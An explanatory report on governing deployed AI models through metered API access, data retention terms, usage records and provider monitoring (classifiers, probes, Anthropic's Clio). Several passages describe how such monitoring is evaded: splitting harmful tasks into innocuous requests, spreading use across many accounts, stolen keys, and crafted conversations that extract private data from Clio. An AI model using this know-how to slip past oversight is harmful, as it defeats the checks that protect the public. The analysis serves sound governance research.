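# Usage-based access and remote monitoring as governance of deployed AI models

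## How AI models are sold as a service, and why that might make them governable

Usage-based access means selling an artificial intelligence (AI) model as a metered service. The company that trained the model keeps it on its own or a partner's machines, and customers send it text over the internet and pay for how much the model processes. Most leading language models reach businesses and public bodies this way. Because every request passes through these machines, the seller may be able to record use, attach conditions to the sale and cut off customers who break them. The idea that these controls could keep a model safe after its release dates back to the first commercial language models.

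A language model consists of its weights, often billions of numbers adjusted during training. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware can run the model, which is called inference. Software first splits the incoming text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The model uses these to compute a probability for every token that might come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the computation until the answer is complete. Each additional token takes computing time, which is one reason developers charge by the token. A customer's software reaches the model through an application programming interface (API), a fixed format for sending requests from one program to another and getting replies. The simplest APIs keep nothing between requests, so a chat application sends the earlier turns of a conversation again with each new question.

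The developer is the company that trained the model and sells access to it. The customer is the business or public body that buys access, and its staff or clients are the end users. Developers often also reach customers through a cloud partner, a company such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft that offers another company's model on its own platform. A hosted model runs on the machines of the developer or a cloud partner, whereas an open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) describes such arrangements as supply chains that split production, deployment and use among several organisations. Each organisation has only a limited view of the rest of the chain, a limit the paper calls the "accountability horizon".

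### One request from a bank

Suppose a bank has built an assistant for its loan officers on Claude, Anthropic's model family. The bank buys access to the model through Amazon Bedrock, an Amazon Web Services (AWS) service that offers models from several developers.

A loan officer asks the assistant to check an applicant's income statement against the bank's lending rules. The bank's application adds its own instructions, attaches the statement and sends all of it to Bedrock with the bank's credential. At this point the bank can see and store everything, including which officer asked. AWS receives the text and the credential, and learns the officer's name only if the application passes it on. Encryption protects the text in transit, and AWS also offers a private connection that keeps the traffic off the public internet.

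Bedrock's software checks the bank's credential and its retention setting. According to AWS's *Data retention*, the bank can set retention for one project or for its whole account in an AWS Region (a geographical group of data centres). A project's setting overrides the account's, and if the bank has chosen neither, the model's default applies. If the bank has ruled out all storage and calls a model that requires it, AWS blocks the request and returns an error.

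Inference then takes place in what AWS calls a Model Deployment Account. AWS's Bedrock team owns and operates one such account for each developer in each Region, and AWS copies the developer's software into it. AWS's *Data protection* states that the developer cannot enter the account and so has no access to Bedrock's logs or to customers' prompts and the model's replies. Anthropic's staff therefore cannot see the income statement that Anthropic's model processes.

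The reply then goes back to the bank. For every model, AWS needs some usage metadata for billing, such as the account, time, model and token count, but not the text. AWS also keeps logs of the prompts and replies for some models. It keeps none for Claude Opus 4.8. For the more capable Claude Fable 5, it normally keeps all traffic for up to 30 days and runs automated checks for abuse on it, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*. AWS staff may review traffic flagged by a classifier, which here is a program that sorts text by type and likelihood of harm. For OpenAI's proprietary models on the same platform, AWS stores only the flagged traffic. The bank can also turn on logging and keep its own full copy of every exchange.

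These answers were different a few months earlier. An older version of AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, still online in June 2026, described the checks as fully automated, with no human review. AWS reserved the right to share classifier metrics with developers, but not prompts or replies. Fable 5 arrived on Bedrock that month under different terms. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reported that customers who wanted the model had to agree to share their prompts and outputs with Anthropic for 30 days, with human review. By November, AWS had declared that setting a legacy mode, stated that it shares no content with developers "today", and taken over the review.

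How a customer buys access to Claude matters as much as the date. Anthropic's *API and data retention* names Anthropic as the data processor, the legal term for a firm that handles data on a customer's behalf, for its own API and for Claude Platform on AWS. On Bedrock, the processor is the cloud partner. A bank that buys Claude through Amazon may therefore be handing its text to Anthropic or to Amazon, depending on whether it signed up for Claude Platform on AWS or Bedrock.

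The arrangement on Google's platform is less clear. Google Cloud tells customers that they must enable sharing of their Fable 5 data with Anthropic, while Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* says the retained data stays in Google's cloud. Both can be true if Anthropic's tools examine the logs there. Google does mention that model providers run automated tools on logged data, but neither company explicitly says how the arrangement works.

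### Processing, storing, reading and training

A customer who asks whether a developer "sees" its data may mean any of four things, and companies make separate promises about each.

A model cannot answer a prompt without processing it. Processing can include automated scans of the text as it passes through, and it can also leave the text in a machine's working memory for a while. According to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention*, Google by default holds inputs and outputs of its Gemini models in memory for up to 24 hours to speed up later requests.

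Storing the text means writing it to a disk or other durable medium, where someone can retrieve it later. Companies can separately restrict who reads it. For the models on which Anthropic requires storage, its staff have no access by default. A small group of approved reviewers may open conversations through a controlled path, for instance after an automated flag, and a tamper-proof log records each access.

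Finally, training means using the text to adjust a model's weights. A provider that promises not to train on customers' data may still store it. Since 1 March 2023, OpenAI has not trained on data from its API unless the customer opts in, but by default it stores abuse-monitoring logs, which may contain prompts and replies, for up to 30 days. Anthropic and Google also rule out training without the customer's permission.

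Some providers also store content while restricting human review. Under one arrangement, OpenAI keeps content in encrypted logs but excludes human review unless the law requires it. Google Cloud may log prompts and responses for one restricted version of its Gemini 4 Argon model for up to 30 days, but it has no right to have a person read them if the customer has a negotiated master agreement.

Zero data retention (ZDR) is a contractual promise not to store a customer's prompts and responses after a request has been processed, subject to stated exceptions. Under Anthropic's version, the company does not keep either "at rest" (in durable storage) once it has sent the reply, but the exceptions are substantial. Anthropic may keep what the law requires, and it may hold conversations flagged by its automated safety systems for up to two years. Some features cannot work without storage, so Anthropic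 keeps a batch of requests for 29 days and uploaded files until the customer deletes them or they expire. Since June 2026, the company's most capable models have not been available under ZDR unless it expressly authorises this.

OpenAI grants zero data retention (ZDR) only to customers it has approved, who then become responsible for ensuring that their users follow its policies. Even for these customers, it scans uploaded images for child sexual abuse material and keeps suspected matches for manual review. Google uses the term even more loosely. It stores the Gemini 4 Argon logs of customers with master agreements for 30 days, but describes them as meeting ZDR standards because they sit inside the customer's environment and no person may review them.

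Developers can still monitor customers in some ways under zero data retention (ZDR). OpenAI keeps account details, usage statistics and billing information, which it treats as "system data", separate from the customer content that ZDR protects. Software can also check each request as it passes. But, with some exceptions, the developer can't go back to an exchange later or compare it with others.

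### From GPT-3 to structured access

The arrangement began in June 2020, when OpenAI offered its new language model, GPT-3, through a "text in, text out" interface instead of publishing the weights. OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons: selling access would help pay for research, few organisations other than big companies could have run such large models, and an interface made it easier to respond to misuse. The company could adjust or withdraw access, which it could not do once people had downloaded a model.

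OpenAI adopted procedures to support the third reason. It started with a private test group and reviewed each proposed product before launch, asking who the end users were and how open-ended the product was. It promised to end access for uses such as harassment, spam and astroturfing (campaigns that imitate grassroots support). OpenAI (2020) announced that by September it had received tens of thousands of applications for access and had licensed GPT-3 to Microsoft for Microsoft's own products. This kind of vetting did not become the norm for AI services. Three years later, Cobbe and colleagues wrote that providers typically make few, if any, checks on customers' identities or intentions, and bill them for each API call.

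*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) turned OpenAI's practice into a general theory. It defines structured access as a controlled interaction between an AI system and its user, set up by technical and often bureaucratic means. Use controls govern who may use the system, for what purpose and with which capabilities, and are meant to prevent harm whether or not the user intends it. Modification and reproduction controls are meant to prevent the user from escaping the use controls by retraining the model or building a copy.

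Shevlane bases his case for cloud delivery on the fact that software is both information and a tool. People can inspect a file of weights and pass it on, and they can also use it. A developer that hands over the information has to decide how much to disclose, and Shevlane argues that no amount is right. He cites the chatbot DialoGPT. Its makers at Microsoft worried about offensive output, so they published the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text. Users could not generate anything with it unless they found substitute code online, which gave them full use of the model. A developer also cannot take information back or be sure that the first recipients will not pass it on.

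Customers can use a hosted model without receiving a copy to inspect or tamper with. The developer can monitor use, block customers who break the rules, set quotas, give different groups different levels of access, and change the rules later. In *Sharing Powerful AI Models*, Shevlane connects the power to withdraw a model with the Collingridge dilemma, the theory that by the time a technology's effects are apparent, it is too late to reverse them. He reviews other ways to control models that run on users' own hardware, such as encrypting the weights or making them so sensitive that any retraining ruins the model, but thinks this kind of control is hard to achieve. He would reserve local delivery for cases that need it, such as self-driving cars that cannot rely on a connection.

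One objection is that this arrangement concentrates power in the developer, which also has a product to sell. Shevlane replies that open release lets everyone use the technology but gives nobody a say in how others use it, and that governments or independent bodies could set the rules of access. His first point is a good answer to people who consider open release democratic. But outside rule-setting was a proposal, and OpenAI itself decided what GPT-3's customers could build.

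### The argument in five premises

The case for governing deployed models through usage-based access can now be put as an argument. Its conclusion is that developers can keep the use of their models acceptably safe after release, by watching that use and stepping in. It has five premises:

1. Metered access leaves records of use.
2. The records reveal dangerous use of the model, or malfunction in it.
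3. Contract and law let the developer look at the records and intervene.
4. The developer does intervene, and in the right cases.
5. The use that matters stays on models governed this way.

The argument needs all five premises. Complete records and every right to inspect them prevent nothing if the developer won't act against a lucrative customer, and even prompt action prevents little if the people cut off can carry on with a model they have downloaded. Each premise may also hold only in part, and the shortfalls compound. For example, if each premise held for 90 percent of the dangerous uses for which the previous ones held, all five would hold for about 59 percent of dangerous uses.

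Shevlane's theory supports some of the premises better than others. He explains well why a hosted model can leave records and why its developer can block a user. But he expressly sets aside legal methods of control, and he lists the privacy of monitored users among the unsolved questions. His reproduction controls may keep a developer's own model from being copied, but they cannot stop a customer from choosing another developer's model. The bank's request went through Bedrock, so AWS holds the records of use, and the company that trained the model cannot see what the loan officer typed.

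## Charging by use: what the meter records and what it does to incentives

The argument's first premise is that metered access leaves records of use. A developer that charges by the token must keep these records to bill its customers, even those with zero data retention. A total token count is not enough, because rates vary by model and sometimes between input and output, as Business Standard explained in August 2026.

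### A usage record without any text

OpenAI lets customers retrieve their own usage figures. The values below come from a sample in OpenAI's *How to use the Usage API and Cost API*, with times reformatted for readability and averages calculated from the totals.

| Field | Sample value | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Start and end time | 17:31 to midnight UTC, 11 January 2025 | When the use took place |
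| Number of requests | 470 | About 1.2 requests a minute |
| Input tokens | 141,201 | About 300 tokens per request |
| Output tokens | 9,756 | About 21 tokens per reply |
| Project, user and API key | Blank | Who sent the requests, if the customer asks for figures broken down this way |

Replies of about 21 tokens are one or two short sentences, so this customer is more likely to be sorting messages or extracting facts from them than writing reports. But the averages may be misleading, because the output total would be the same if 469 requests had each produced one token and the last had produced 9,287.

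Anthropic's *Usage and Cost API* reports totals by the day, hour or minute, and counts the use of tools that run on Anthropic's servers, such as web search. Customers can also break the figures down by model, by where inference took place and by whether a request's context was above or below 200,000 tokens. A customer that regularly exceeds that threshold is probably sending the model very long documents or a lot of code.

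Anthropic counts cached input separately from new input. Cached input is text that the model has recently processed and the system has saved for reuse, usually billed at a lower price. A large share of cached input suggests that an application sends the same long instructions with every request. Many models also produce reasoning tokens, which are intermediate steps written before the answer. A high count suggests harder problems, such as mathematics or programming, but a customer can also raise the count on easy questions by choosing a setting that makes the model think for longer.

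These figures are most useful when they change. Suppose the bank's loan assistant normally handles 2,000 requests on a weekday and almost none at weekends. One Sunday night, 60,000 requests arrive under the bank's key, with hardly any cached input and ten times the usual share of reasoning tokens. Someone may have stolen the key, or the bank may be rechecking old loans after changing its lending rules. Whoever runs the service can't tell which from the record, but has a reason to call the bank and knows what time to ask about.

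Small-scale misuse leaves no such trace. A loan officer who asks the assistant to forge an income statement may use about as many tokens as a colleague who asks it to check a real one. Usage metadata can show how much a customer used a model and when, but it reveals little about why, so developers also analyse the text of prompts where they are allowed to.

In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) examined how far providers already have the tools to govern AI at the point of use. The taxonomy covers twenty mechanisms and draws on the documentation of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google's Vertex AI and, in less depth, AWS Bedrock. Ansari found per-request token accounting in commercial use at all four. The provider records the tokens each request consumes, returns the record to the caller, uses it for billing and keeps it with its request logs. All four also count reasoning tokens and cached text separately.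 None reports the energy a request uses.

In models with a "mixture of experts" design, each token activates only part of the network, and metadata on which parts were active might reveal more about purpose. Ansari suggests that these logs could be used to distinguish programming from recalling facts, for example, without anyone reading the text. No provider in the study exposes these logs to customers, and a label such as "programming" would cover both ordinary software and malware.

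Ansari rates token accounting as "currently deployable", meaning only that the technology is in commercial use, not that its records would satisfy a regulator or withstand an adversary. When Ansari tested the mechanisms against different adversaries, token accounting failed against a state that runs models on its own machines, because no outside provider is counting the tokens. Ansari also warns against using volume to identify dangerous capability. As models become more efficient, the same capability takes less computation, so a threshold set for today's models will increasingly miss what it was meant to catch.

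### Tying the record to a responsible party

A token count is useful for enforcement only if the provider can trace it to someone. Payment usually provides the first link, since a customer has to supply a card or agree to be invoiced. The provider then issues a key, a secret string that the customer's software sends with each request, and charges all use of the key to the customer's account.

Providers can check identity more closely, but Ansari distinguishes these checks from the full "know your customer" checks that financial regulation requires. AWS identifies callers through its general system for managing access to cloud services and keeps an audit log. Anthropic's privacy policy allows for identity documents and biometric data in defined circumstances. Google requires customers to consent explicitly to additional terms before using certain advanced models.

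Access tiers and rate limits restrict what an account can do before the provider knows much about it. In the documentation that Ansari saved in May 2026, Anthropic's lowest paid tier allowed 50 requests and 30,000 input tokens a minute, and its fourth tier allowed 4,000 requests and up to 10 million input tokens a minute. OpenAI had a free tier and five paid ones, which customers reached by paying a total of $5, $50, $100, $250 and $1,000. These thresholds measure spending, so a well-funded criminal could meet them as easily as a hospital could. They make it more expensive to start again after losing an account, and they give the provider time to watch new customers before they can send requests in bulk.

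Even Anthropic's lowest limit permits 72,000 requests a day. That might hinder someone trying to copy a model's abilities by collecting millions of its answers, but not someone who needs ten good answers about a pathogen. A customer can also get around the limit by opening more accounts. Eighty accounts in the lowest tier can together send as many requests a minute as one in the fourth. If the accounts use different names and cards, the provider's records show eighty customers with ordinary usage instead of one with alarming usage.

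If someone steals a key, the thief's requests appear under the victim's name, and the victim pays for them. OpenAI lets business customers restrict access to approved network addresses or require a cryptographic certificate as well as the key. These measures make a copied key much less useful, but customers have to set them up. Without them, the first sign of theft may be an unusual pattern in the usage figures or a surprising bill.

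Resale, which is often legitimate, puts another party between the developer and the user. OpenRouter, which sells access to many developers' models through one interface, keeps its own records of the model, provider, tokens, requests and cost. The developer may see only OpenRouter's account unless OpenRouter passes on information that identifies its customer. Someone who quietly sells logins to a personal account also hides users from the developer, and has no reason to keep records or help identify them. In both cases the developer can cut off the account but may not be able to tell which user caused the trouble.

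### What Microsoft learned without reading the data

In September 2025, Microsoft disabled services for a unit of the Israeli military, based largely on its own business records. The case concerned cloud storage as well as AI, but it is a good test of how useful such records can be when the customer is a state whose data the provider has promised not to look at.

After an earlier investigation, Microsoft (2025) reported in May 2025 that it had interviewed dozens of employees and reviewed documents, and had found no evidence that Israel's Ministry of Defense had broken Microsoft's terms or used its technology to harm people in Gaza. The company added that it could not see what customers did with its software on their own servers, or what the ministry did on clouds run by other companies.

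On 6 August, The Guardian reported that the Israeli military was using Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, to store recordings of phone calls obtained through mass surveillance of Palestinian civilians. Microsoft's standard terms prohibit this use, and the company hired the law firm Covington & Burling to investigate. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith (2025), told employees on 25 September that the company had found evidence supporting "elements" of the story. He said the evidence came from records including financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages. These records contained evidence that the Israeli defence ministry had consumed Azure storage in the Netherlands and used AI services. Davies and Abraham (2025), in *Israel/OPT*, identified the customer as Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence agency.

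The records could confirm that the ministry was using particular services in a particular place, but not that the stored files were phone calls, whose calls they were or what the military did with them. Leaked documents reportedly referred to 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data in the Netherlands, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones* (2026), but it was unclear how much of it belonged to Unit 8200. Drone footage could take up as much storage as recorded calls. The Guardian's sources said the military had used the recordings to prepare airstrikes, but Microsoft could not confirm or rule this out from a storage bill.

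Smith thanked The Guardian because its sources had information that Microsoft's privacy commitments prevented it from getting. The earlier review had failed to identify a problem, but in August Microsoft had what it called "additional and precise allegations". Microsoft may not have looked at storage figures in May at all. Either way, it did not use the ministry's consumption to find the violation until someone outside the company had described it.

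Much of the useful evidence may not have come from metering either. A large government contract produces emails, meetings and requests for technical help, and Covington could search these for signs of what the customer intended. A developer has far less to search if a customer signed up online with a credit card. Staff who deal with the customer can also be an obstacle. The Decoder, citing the Israeli newspaper Globes, reports that Microsoft examined whether its Israeli subsidiary had been open enough with headquarters about the ministry's use of its systems.

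Microsoft acted without determining what the files contained. According to its *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, published in June 2026, Microsoft gave the ministry a chance to show that its use of the disabled services complied with the terms. This shifts some of the burden of showing compliance to the customer, which can inspect its own data. A developer that sees suspicious usage metadata but has no right to read the prompts could do the same, although an honest customer may have good reasons to keep its work confidential. The ministry reportedly planned to move the data to a competing cloud.

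### Engines sold by the flying hour

Charging by use also affects the seller's incentives. Aircraft engines are the standard example of this working well. Under a traditional time-and-materials contract, an airline pays the manufacturer for parts and labour whenever an engine needs repair, so the manufacturer can earn more from an engine that breaks down more often. Rolls-Royce pioneered an alternative called Power by the Hour, in which the airline pays for each hour its aircraft fly. The manufacturer pays for repairs and loses revenue while the engine is in the workshop.

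In *Impact of Performance-Based Contracting on Product Reliability*, Guajardo, Cohen and colleagues (2012) used maintenance records supplied by Rolls-Royce, covering July 2002 to July 2007, to test whether performance-based contracts make engines more reliable. They analysed 305 engines, belonging to 48 customers, that had needed at least one unplanned removal from an aircraft. About 79 percent were on contracts paid by the flying hour. They measured reliability as the average number of flying hours between unplanned removals.

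In the raw data, engines paid for by the hour lasted 6,575 hours between removals, compared with 6,016 for the others, a difference of about 10 percent. In an ordinary regression that controlled for engine age, flight length, the size of the customer's fleet and other factors, the estimated difference fell to 30 hours, far too small to distinguish from zero.

But airlines choose their contracts, and an airline that expects to work its engines hard has more reason to pay by the hour, because the manufacturer then bears the cost of breakdowns. If hard-worked engines are concentrated in hourly contracts, a simple comparison will make those contracts look worse than they are. Guajardo and colleagues therefore used a two-stage model. They first estimated each engine's probability of being on an hourly contract from the customer's fleet and region and the age of the engine model. They then used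 that estimate to correct the reliability comparison for unobserved differences between customers. After the correction, hourly contracts added about 2,500 flying hours between removals (95 percent confidence interval roughly 900 to 4,200), which they report as an improvement of 25 to 40 percent.

They also found signs of how this happened. Engines on hourly contracts had more planned maintenance, averaging 0.56 planned removals each over the five years, compared with 0.35 for other engines. The benefit persisted after they allowed for this difference, which suggests that Rolls-Royce also took more care during each visit, for instance by replacing parts before they failed.

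This is reasonable evidence that payment by use can improve reliability, but the size of the effect depends heavily on the correction. The first stage included no variable that affected the choice of contract but could safely be left out of the reliability equation, so the method relied on assumptions about the distribution of unobserved factors. The share of engines that needed at least one unplanned removal was also almost identical under both kinds of contract, at about 40 percent.

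A developer paid by the token earns nothing while its service is down, just as Rolls-Royce earns nothing from a grounded aircraft. But when the model works and gives a bad answer, the customer still pays for the tokens, and pays more if it has to ask again. In this respect, charging by the token looks more like a time-and-materials contract, where the supplier bills for the resources it uses whether or not the result is any good. Competition limits how far a developer can exploit this, since customers can switch to a model that needs fewer attempts.

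The comparison with aircraft engines fails entirely for misuse. An engine failure hurts the airline and, under an hourly contract, the manufacturer. When a fraudster uses a model to write convincing messages to pensioners, the fraudster and the developer both make money and the pensioners bear the loss. A more reliable model may even make the harm worse.

### When cutting off a customer pays

A developer may still cut off such a customer out of principle, or because the law requires it. It is useful to ask when it would do so purely out of self-interest. Let *p* be the probability that the suspected misuse is real, *t* the chance that the developer has to pay for it, through the courts or through lost business, and *L* the amount it would then lose. If it cuts the customer off, it gives up a profit *M*. If its suspicion was wrong, it also bears a cost *W*, such as a lawsuit or the loss of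 other customers who fear the same treatment. Cutting the customer off pays when:

*p* × *t* × *L* > *M* + (1 − *p*) × *W*

Suppose a customer brings in $1 million of profit a year, and cutting it off by mistake would cost the developer a further $500,000. The misuse, if real, would do $100 million of damage to other people. The developer has a 20 percent chance of being held responsible, in which case it would lose $20 million. With these invented figures, the developer benefits from cutting the customer off only if it is more than 33 percent sure that the misuse is real. If it had to count the full $100 million as its own loss, that threshold would fall to about 1.5 percent. Between those two levels, the developer gains by continuing to sell, but the public would be better off if it stopped.

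If a small customer's account brings in $1,000 of profit and a mistake costs $10,000, the developer's threshold for the same misuse falls to about 0.3 percent. A self-interested developer would therefore be quick to ban small accounts and slow to confront large ones, even when the danger is identical. A high number of bans would then be weak evidence of how the developer treats its most valuable customers.

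Publicity changes the result by making the developer more likely to be held responsible. If the developer in the first example were certain to be held responsible, its threshold would fall from 33 percent to about 7 percent. Microsoft was much closer to that position after The Guardian's story than before it. Microsoft also limited its losses by disabling only specified subscriptions and continuing to sell other services to the ministry. Its incentives to act were much stronger in September than in May, though this doesn't prove that money drove the decision, which Smith presented as a matter of principle.

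The calculation leaves out what the customer does next. If the customer switches to another model and causes the same damage, the developer avoids the liability but the public gains nothing. The calculation also assumes the level of suspicion is fixed, although a developer partly chooses how much to find out. Records that could prove misuse might also prove in court that the developer knew about it. Depending on the law, this risk could encourage a developer to act on what it finds or discourage it from looking.

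### Flat fees and payment by outcome

Under a flat fee, such as a monthly subscription, each additional request adds to the developer's computing costs but not to its revenue. The developer therefore has a financial reason to restrict unusually heavy users, some of whom may be reselling access or running automated attacks. It has no such reason to act against a subscriber who misuses the model a few times a month, and banning that person would lose the fee. The developer still has to meter use under a flat fee to enforce its limits.

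Payment by outcome is closer to the engine contract. The bank could pay for each loan file that a later audit confirms the assistant checked correctly, and pay nothing for errors. The developer would then have a financial reason to prevent bad answers. But it would need the bank to share the audit results, which may be more sensitive than token counts. The developer might also concentrate on whatever the audit measures. Guajardo and colleagues raise a similar concern about engines, since a supplier paid by the flying hour could invest in faster repairs or more spare parts instead of greater reliability.

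Outcome pricing does nothing to discourage misuse when the customer decides what counts as success. A fraudster would willingly pay for each victim who sends money, and the developer would then earn more the better the fraud worked.

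## How developers monitor hosted models for misuse and malfunction

The argument's second premise is that records of use reveal when a model is being used dangerously or is malfunctioning. Billing records alone seldom reveal this, so developers also analyse the text of prompts and replies. Software checks each request in real time. Developers that keep the text can also study past traffic, compare sessions and accounts, and ask staff to read suspicious cases.

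### Warning signs proposed in 2020

In *Monitoring Misuse for Accountable ‘Artificial Intelligence as a Service’* (2020), Javadi, Cloete and colleagues at the University of Cambridge proposed that cloud providers look for misuse in patterns of customer activity. They pointed out that providers already held some of the necessary data because they billed for each transaction. At the time, cloud companies mainly sold narrow AI services, such as translation and face detection, and most of the paper's examples concerned face and object recognition.

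| Pattern of use | What it might indicate | Data the provider needs |
|---|---|---|
| A high rate of face-detection requests | Surveillance of a population | Usage metadata |
| Many faces in one image or video | Surveillance of a population | The model's results |
| Many different faces over time | Surveillance of a population | Counts of matches, or the images themselves |
| Repeated searches for one person | Tracking of an individual | Stored images and results |
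| Objects on a watch list, such as placards | Screening of protests | The model's results |

Javadi and colleagues also wanted providers to notice risks that nobody had listed in advance. A provider could compare a customer's activity with its own past activity and with that of other customers. A shop that suddenly sent thousands of images to a face service would stand out in both comparisons. They added that attempts to reverse-engineer a model might come from several accounts at once. They stressed that such patterns are often only indications of misuse. A company that sorts wedding photographs, for example, also analyses many faces.

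Language models have weakened the simplest of these signs. In 2020, a customer's choice of a face service revealed part of its purpose. A language model does thousands of different jobs through one interface, so a high request rate is as consistent with translation as with fraud. Most of the evidence about purpose is now in the text, but providers can use language models to read it, which makes examining millions of conversations practical.

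### Checking each request as it passes

The fastest layer of monitoring is a classifier that runs on every request. It scores the prompt, the reply or both for each kind of harm. If a score exceeds a threshold, the system can block the exchange or flag it for later review. Some developers also use probes, which are small classifiers that run on the numbers a model computes internally while processing text. Anthropic has expanded its probes to look for behaviour typical of the most dangerous hackers.

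This layer needs only the current request, so it can work under zero data retention. It can cover a long conversation if the application resends the earlier turns with each request. It is the only layer fast enough to stop a harmful answer before the user receives it.

The main weakness of monitoring text is that the harm may lie outside it. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a group of dating apps that used Claude to play invented singles, who sent about 2.36 million messages in two weeks. The apps mixed in about three of these personas for each real person and charged users to keep talking. Claude's instructions resembled those of an ordinary companion app, and according to Anthropic, no individual exchange revealed the deception or the charging. A better classifier might have noticed the instruction never to admit to being automated, but many legitimate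 role-play games include similar instructions.

People can also split a harmful task into many requests that each look harmless. A classifier that examines the requests one at a time may label every one correctly and still fail to detect the harmful task they add up to.

### Going back to stored traffic

A developer that stores prompts and replies can examine them again later with a slower, more expensive model or a new classifier. It can also follow up on outside information, as when Anthropic found a Russian influence operation in the Central African Republic after a tip from the investigative project All Eyes on Wagner.

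Stored text can also link an account to activity on other platforms. Help Net Security's *Fraudsters integrate ChatGPT into global scam campaigns* (2026) reproduces OpenAI's evidence from one operation, in which six posts from six different X accounts match a batch of comments generated by a single ChatGPT account. OpenAI needed some record of ChatGPT's output to make that match.

Later analysis can miss misuse if the developer never logged the relevant activity or has already deleted the logs. For most of its own models, Google Cloud logs a customer's prompts only after a classifier has detected suspicious activity, and may then keep them for up to 90 days. This protects the privacy of most users, but if the classifier misses the first signs of misuse, there are no logs of them to analyze later. Storing everything for 30 days avoids that problem, but the relevant logs may be gone by the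 time a journalist exposes an operation.

### Why comparing sessions requires stored data

Cross-session detection means finding misuse or malfunction by analysing many requests, sessions or accounts together. If someone sends one request on Monday and a related one on Thursday, software that checks Thursday's request can connect the two only if some information about Monday's still exists. Answering a prompt does not change the model's weights, so someone has to record that information separately.

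To monitor use without storing the full text of exchanges with a model, a developer could keep a running count of how often its classifiers flagged each account. It could also keep fingerprints of the text. Google's terms for a restricted version of Gemini 4 Argon allow automated processing of logs into "anonymized shingles". In text matching, shingles are short, overlapping runs of words, and two documents that share many of them probably have a common source.

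These substitutes reveal less about customers, but they also limit what the developer can find. A count of flags doesn't reveal harm that the classifiers missed. Shingles can expose a template reused across many accounts, but they miss the same request in different words. The developer also has to decide what to extract before it knows what it will be looking for. If it learns of a new kind of fraud in June, it can search May's traffic for it only if May's fingerprints happen to contain the relevant information. A reviewer also can't judge an alarm from a list of numbers.

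Cross-session detection therefore works best with stored text, though someone other than the developer can store it. Who stores the text is central to the 2026 dispute. Developers have also found ways to analyse stored text without staff reading most of it.

### How Clio sorts conversations

In Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, Anthropic's researchers described a tool that finds patterns across millions of conversations. Anthropic renamed it Anthropic Insights in August 2026. It works in stages:

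1. A language model summarises each conversation in a sentence or so, under instructions to leave out private details. Other attributes, such as the language and the number of turns, go into the record too.
2. A second model converts each summary into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Summaries with similar meanings get similar numbers.
3. An algorithm called k-means sorts the embeddings into a chosen number of clusters. It assigns each one to the nearest of several central points, moves each point to the average of its members, and repeats the process until the clusters settle.
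4. A language model reads a sample of summaries from each cluster and writes a title and description, again without private details.
5. The software groups related clusters into broader categories, so that an analyst can start with a few dozen topics and work down to thousands.

One person in a public dataset asked for a caption for a video about why small local businesses should use video marketing. Clio summarised this as a request for a social media caption, put it in a cluster of requests for "engaging social media captions", and placed that cluster under digital marketing. An analyst could learn how common such requests were without reading this one.

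Besides the instructions to omit private details, Clio discards clusters that contain too few accounts or conversations. Another model then checks the remaining descriptions and removes any cluster that reveals private information. In an audit of 5,000 conversations, Tamkin and colleagues found no private data in the final clusters. Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) argue in *CLIOPATRA* that these protections are insufficient, because they were able to extract private information from their own copy of the system by inserting specially written conversations.

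Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio's accuracy on 19,476 artificial conversations that they generated on known topics in several languages. Clio assigned 94 percent to the right broad category, compared with 5 percent for random guessing. This is good evidence that Clio can sort conversations by subject, but it does not measure how much misuse Clio finds, because people who misuse a model may disguise the subject, and the artificial conversations were not written to deceive. Processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49, or a twentieth of a cent each.

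When Anthropic uses Clio for safety investigations, it turns off the minimum cluster sizes and the final privacy check, and a small number of authorised staff can trace results to individual accounts. Clio therefore protects individual conversations much less in searches for misuse than in research on general usage. Anthropic also runs these investigations on part of its API traffic, but excludes some accounts, including those of trusted organisations with zero data retention agreements.

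In one investigation, Clio revealed a large cluster of requests from many accounts for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but together they showed that a network of automated accounts was producing spam, and Anthropic removed the network. Another cluster contained sexual role-play requests with the same elaborate structure. A search for identical text would have missed several of them because their wording varied, though their meaning was similar.

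But Clio needs many similar conversations to form a cluster. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that it is not useful for finding a single example of extreme misuse. A person who asks once for help with a biological weapon would leave no pattern for it to find. Developers have to rely on classifiers for such cases, and classifiers produce more false alarms for each real case when the misuse is rare.

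### Ten thousand false alarms

Suppose a model handles 10 million conversations, 100 of which are harmful. A classifier that detects 95 percent of the harmful conversations and flags only 0.1 percent of the rest would flag 95 harmful conversations and about 10,000 harmless ones. Less than 1 percent of the flagged conversations would be harmful.

This is the base-rate problem. The classifier is accurate by ordinary standards, but harmless conversations outnumber harmful ones by about 100,000 to one, so even a small false-positive rate produces far more false alarms than real ones. For half of the alarms to be real, the classifier would have to wrongly flag only about one in 105,000 harmless conversations.

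Combining evidence across sessions can help a lot. Suppose that the 10 million conversations come from a million accounts with ten conversations each, and that ten accounts are responsible for all 100 harmful ones. The developer could investigate only accounts with several flags. If the classifier's mistakes are independent, the results are as follows.

| When the developer investigates | Real cases | False alarms | Share that are real |
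|---|---|---|---|
| Any flagged conversation | 95 conversations | About 10,000 conversations | 0.9% |
| An account with at least two flags | 10 accounts | About 45 accounts | 18% |
| An account with at least three flags | 10 accounts | About 0.1 accounts | 99% |

An innocent account has a one in a thousand chance of a false flag in each conversation, so it very rarely reaches three flags in ten conversations, while a harmful account almost always does. With the same classifier, the developer can now find all ten harmful accounts with almost no wasted effort.

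In practice, however, classifiers' mistakes are not independent. Using Clio, Tamkin and colleagues found that Anthropic's classifiers repeatedly flagged certain kinds of harmless conversation, including security-related programming questions, requests for CV advice, and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters. A company that tests its clients' computer security might set off the classifier every day.

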